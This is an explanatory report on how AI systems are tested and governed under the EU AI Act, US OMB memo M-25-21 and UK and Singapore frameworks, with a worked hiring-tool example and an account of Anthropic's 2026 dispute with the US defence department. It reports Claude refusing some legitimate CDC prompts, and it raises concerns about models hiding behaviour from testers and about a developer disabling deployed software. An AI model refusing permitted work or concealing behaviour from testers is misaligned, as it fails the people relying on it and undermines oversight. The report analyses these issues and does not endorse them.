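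A general exception also covers systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk. It applies to narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting departures from past decisions, and preparing material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The maker decides whether the exception applies and must document its reasons. Because the maker makes this decision itself, it has an incentive to describe its product as "preparatory".

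For most other uses there is no duty to test, although a chatbot's maker generally has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. That is fair, since a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without these protections for another 16 months.

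### What a test has to include

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to look for risks in the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system before selling it. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so the maker has to choose what to measure and what counts as a pass before it sees the results.

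It is a good rule for a company to write down its pass mark before deciding whether to launch, because that makes it harder to talk itself into launching. In April 2025, with a launch waiting, OpenAI had to decide how much its testers' unease should count against good A/B results.

However, the Act sets no pass marks. A maker could choose a lenient threshold, meet it, and have its paperwork in order. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the maker also certifies its own compliance and needs no outside approval first.

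Article 60 allows makers to test Annex III systems on real people before release, under conditions that include these:

- The maker submits a plan to the national authority and gets its approval. In most countries, 30 days of silence counts as a yes.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of another six.
- The people in the test give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose, but then the test must not harm the people in it.
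- Qualified staff oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard anything the system decides.

The last condition rules out a lot, including letting an untried system send ambulances, because nobody can undo the harm from a late one. A company could instead run the system silently while human dispatchers made the decisions. Penda Health ran its system this way for half of its clinicians. The cybersecurity tests of 2026 would have failed the consent condition, because nobody had asked the people they harmed.

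### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads applications and gives employers a ranked shortlist. The figures below are invented.

Annex III lists tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The company can't use the exception for preparatory tasks, even if its shortlist only prepares the recruiter's decision, because the tool predicts how well each person would do the job, which is profiling. A tool that only converted CVs into a standard layout could probably use the exception. If the company added a feature that read applicants' emotions in video interviews, the ban would cover that feature.

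**Metrics.** The company measures the miss rate, the share of qualified applicants that the tool leaves off the shortlist. It limits this rate to 10% overall and the gap between men and women to 3 percentage points. To find out who is qualified, it has experienced recruiters read the applications without seeing the tool's ranking. Judging the tool against past hiring decisions would be cheaper, but a tool that had copied an old bias would then score well.

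The company also needs to know applicants' sex and, for other comparisons, their ethnicity or disabilities, which privacy law protects. The 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

The tool misses 24 of the 400 qualified men in the test (6%) and 44 of the 400 qualified women (11%). The overall miss rate of 8.5% passes, but the 5-point gap between men and women fails. The company would have released the tool if it had measured only the overall rate.

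The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points, so it might be within the limit. But the company has to show that its product passes, and a sample this small could hardly do that. Even if the tool treated both groups identically, the company would need about 660 qualified people in each group to reduce the margin of error to 3 points.

The company still doesn't know how recruiters use the ranking. Under Article 60, it could run a field test at a few employers, where staff would read every application regardless of rank so that no one loses a job to a software error. It could add fictional strong applications near the bottom of the list and count how many the recruiters pick out. If they pick out one in five, human review isn't much of a safeguard. One weakness of the test is that applicants who want the job may feel unable to refuse consent.

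The company should not sell this version. After fixing it, the company should test it on new applications, because changes tuned to the old 800 would perform better on those than on others. If the new version passes, the first customers could keep reading a random sample of rejected applications. Otherwise, they would never learn about the good applicants the tool turned away.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

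The US has no equivalent law for the whole economy, but the federal government has rules for its own use of AI. OMB, the White House budget office, issued the current version, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both this version and the Biden administration's to the same decade of advocacy. The requirement for minimum safety practices survived a change of administration that ended many other AI policies.

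Unlike the EU, which starts from a list of uses, M-25-21 starts from the role of the AI's output. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. According to ML Strategies (2025), this includes decisions about access to employment, so an agency that hired people from the ranked shortlist would probably be covered.

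An agency must test a high-impact system before using it. According to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the test must simulate expected real-world outcomes. The agency must also assess the system's impact, train the people overseeing it, and give those affected a way to appeal. If the system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop or pause using it.

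The meaning of "principal" matters because an agency can argue that its officials make the decisions and the software only advises them. The agency could test this by giving similar officials the same file with different recommendations attached. If their decisions follow the recommendations, the software has a large part in the outcome, even if the written procedures leave the decisions to officials.

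An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical work. Agencies must publish their waivers with a justification, according to National Law Review. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* says they also had 365 days to document their compliance, and puts the deadline in early April 2026. Agencies mostly report their own compliance. The published waivers show outsiders which requirements an agency skipped, but they wouldn't reveal a poor test that the agency recorded as done, because that wouldn't require a waiver.

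### Advice from Singapore and Britain

Neither set of rules explains how to design a good test. Singapore's government-backed AI Verify Foundation tried to find out by running tests in its 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that were using or about to use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

The participants had to work out which risks mattered for their own product, which took more effort than many expected. Hardly anyone had suitable test data, so people and AI models had to write realistic and difficult cases. Testing only the final answer was often not enough. If a system looks up documents before it answers, for example, testers can locate a fault much more easily by checking whether it found the right ones. Participants also found AI judges useful, provided people checked the judges' ratings against their own.

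*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) describes a framework by the UK civil service's testing community. Under this government guidance, departments first classify the risk, considering legal rights, safety, the scale of use and how new the technology is, and then test in proportion to it. A tool that corrects typing errors needs light checks, while one that could endanger lives may need an outside audit.

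During planning, a department writes down its targets, such as the highest acceptable error rate, much as Article 9 requires. It then chooses from nine categories of tests, including checks of input data, fairness, resistance to attacks and speed, as well as trials with users. The testers recommend deploying, deploying with conditions or doing more work, and a governance board decides. If a gap between groups remains, someone has to knowingly accept it and record why.

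The framework covers failures unusually well. Before launch, departments check that staff can override the system, undo its decisions and shut it down. They also check how long a shutdown takes. The framework also warns that staff may lose the skills they need to catch errors once a machine does most of the work.

The framework treats a high rate of human overrides as a possible sign of a weak model or of low trust. A low rate could mean that the model works well or that staff have stopped reading its output. Testers can plant errors to check whether staff are still reading.

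Boban describes the framework as a living tool rather than a rigid standard, so a department can adapt it. That flexibility makes sense when one document has to cover both a typing aid and a benefits system, but a department under pressure to launch could also remove the parts it finds inconvenient.

### Uses that developers rule out

Developers also restrict how customers use their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and medical care without human review. They also barred tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified person to review the output in several similar areas when a business used Claude to serve the public. An employer could therefore break its contract by letting a model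 reject applicants without human review, even in a country where doing so is legal.

These rules are hard to enforce. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training, safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and the usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't directly see how the defence department uses the model. The usage limits there are contractual promises that Anthropic would have to trust the customer to keep.

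Technical limits can block people the developer never meant to stop. In 2025, the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work. A short trial with the agency's real questions would probably have revealed the problem before anyone depended on the tool.

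### The dispute over military use

The EU Act exempts military and national security uses, and M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War) over two uses was therefore about a contract.

The department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

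| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally labels Anthropic a supply chain risk |
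| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside a designation made under one law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds Anthropic's exclusion under another law |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). His main objection on weapons was that current AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets with no person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. His objection on surveillance was about rights. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant,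 and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The department argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the department could call them in real time to request an exception. Military planners would not want to depend on such a call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael thought this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

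Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) makes the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it creates operational uncertainty if it becomes essential to a mission and keeps control over lawful uses.

The department also said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have prevented little that the department wanted to do, and the dispute was mainly about who gets to set them.

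The two courts applied different definitions. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin found no basis for believing Anthropic would do this, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and two of the three judges held that good intentions are no defence. They found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, which would not include a company that openly holds a customer to its terms.

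Both rulings stand for now, so the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the broader law. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

### What better tests could settle

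Better tests could help most with the objection to autonomous weapons, because much of it concerns reliability. Suppose both sides agreed that a weapon may choose a wrong target no more than once in 10,000 decisions. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this limit would take about 30,000 independent decisions in realistic trials without an error. Simulation could provide that many decisions, but an enemy would look for situations that the trials had left out, as attackers do with browser agents, so the testers would need a skilled opposing team that could adapt after every failure.

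Even after a perfect test result, people would still have to decide whether one wrong target in 10,000 is acceptable and who is responsible for it. The department's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can revise this policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department must tell Congress about any change within 30 days. A developer that agreed to "all lawful uses" would also be accepting any uses that later changes to the policy and the law allowed.

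Tests could settle much less about surveillance. Anthropic raised one practical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and testers could measure how often that happens. But the main objection is the danger to privacy, which grows as the system improves, because a tool that matched every record to the right person would be better at surveillance. Congress and the courts should decide whether the government should be able to build profiles of people from these records.

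The department's doubts about Claude are partly testable too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This is a strange reason to exclude one company, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. Unpredictability is also a reason to keep any model from choosing targets alone.

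The department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for use. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain why such tests would fail to catch hidden biases.

The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes every new version in training, and that the department can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The court has a point, because a test that finds no problems in today's model doesn't cover next year's, and testers can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. But the department could test next year's model too, and keep the old one while it looked for another supplier. That would be inconvenient, but much less drastic than treating the company as a security threat.

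The remaining disagreement is about the government's authority, on which reliability scores have no bearing. Both sides accept that the department may choose its suppliers, and Anthropic offered to help it move to another one. A customer that wants no limits and a supplier that insists on two can stop doing business, but the government went further, which is why they are in court. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

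### Assistants that fit no list

Critics of lists like Annex III object that the riskiest conversations may happen in products that no list covers. The EU Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the maker defines in its instructions and advertising. A hospital's system for sorting emergency patients is high-risk, but a general chatbot usually isn't, even when someone with a sudden, severe headache asks it whether to go to hospital, as people did in the Oxford trial's scenarios. The personal crises that people brought to ChatGPT in 2025 probably wouldn't have made it high-risk either.

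Workplace uses can escape the restrictions in the same way. A manager who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five has recreated the ranking tool. Under the Act, a business that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the maker's duties, including testing. This rule closes the legal gap, but the manager is unlikely to know about it.

The objection can go too far. If every assistant that might receive a medical question were high-risk, makers would have to write tests for an almost unlimited set of uses. General assistants are also covered by other parts of the Act. Its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to any system, and the makers of the most capable general models must assess large-scale risks, although that duty applies to the model and not to the products built on it.

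M-25-21 avoids part of the problem because its definition depends on how an agency uses the output, not on what the product is called. It would cover an official who relied on a general chatbot to refuse a benefit, but not a citizen who relied on the same chatbot when deciding not to apply.

A better approach would be to add a trigger based on actual use. If a product's traffic showed that more than a specified number of people were using it for urgent medical decisions, for example, the developer would have to test it for that use against thresholds set in advance. The trigger should be a number of people rather than a share of users, since even 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025 would have been 80,000 people. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning among its users show that a company can roughly measure uses this rare. The rule would also have to require companies to measure these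 uses while protecting users' privacy, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid testing would be not to count.
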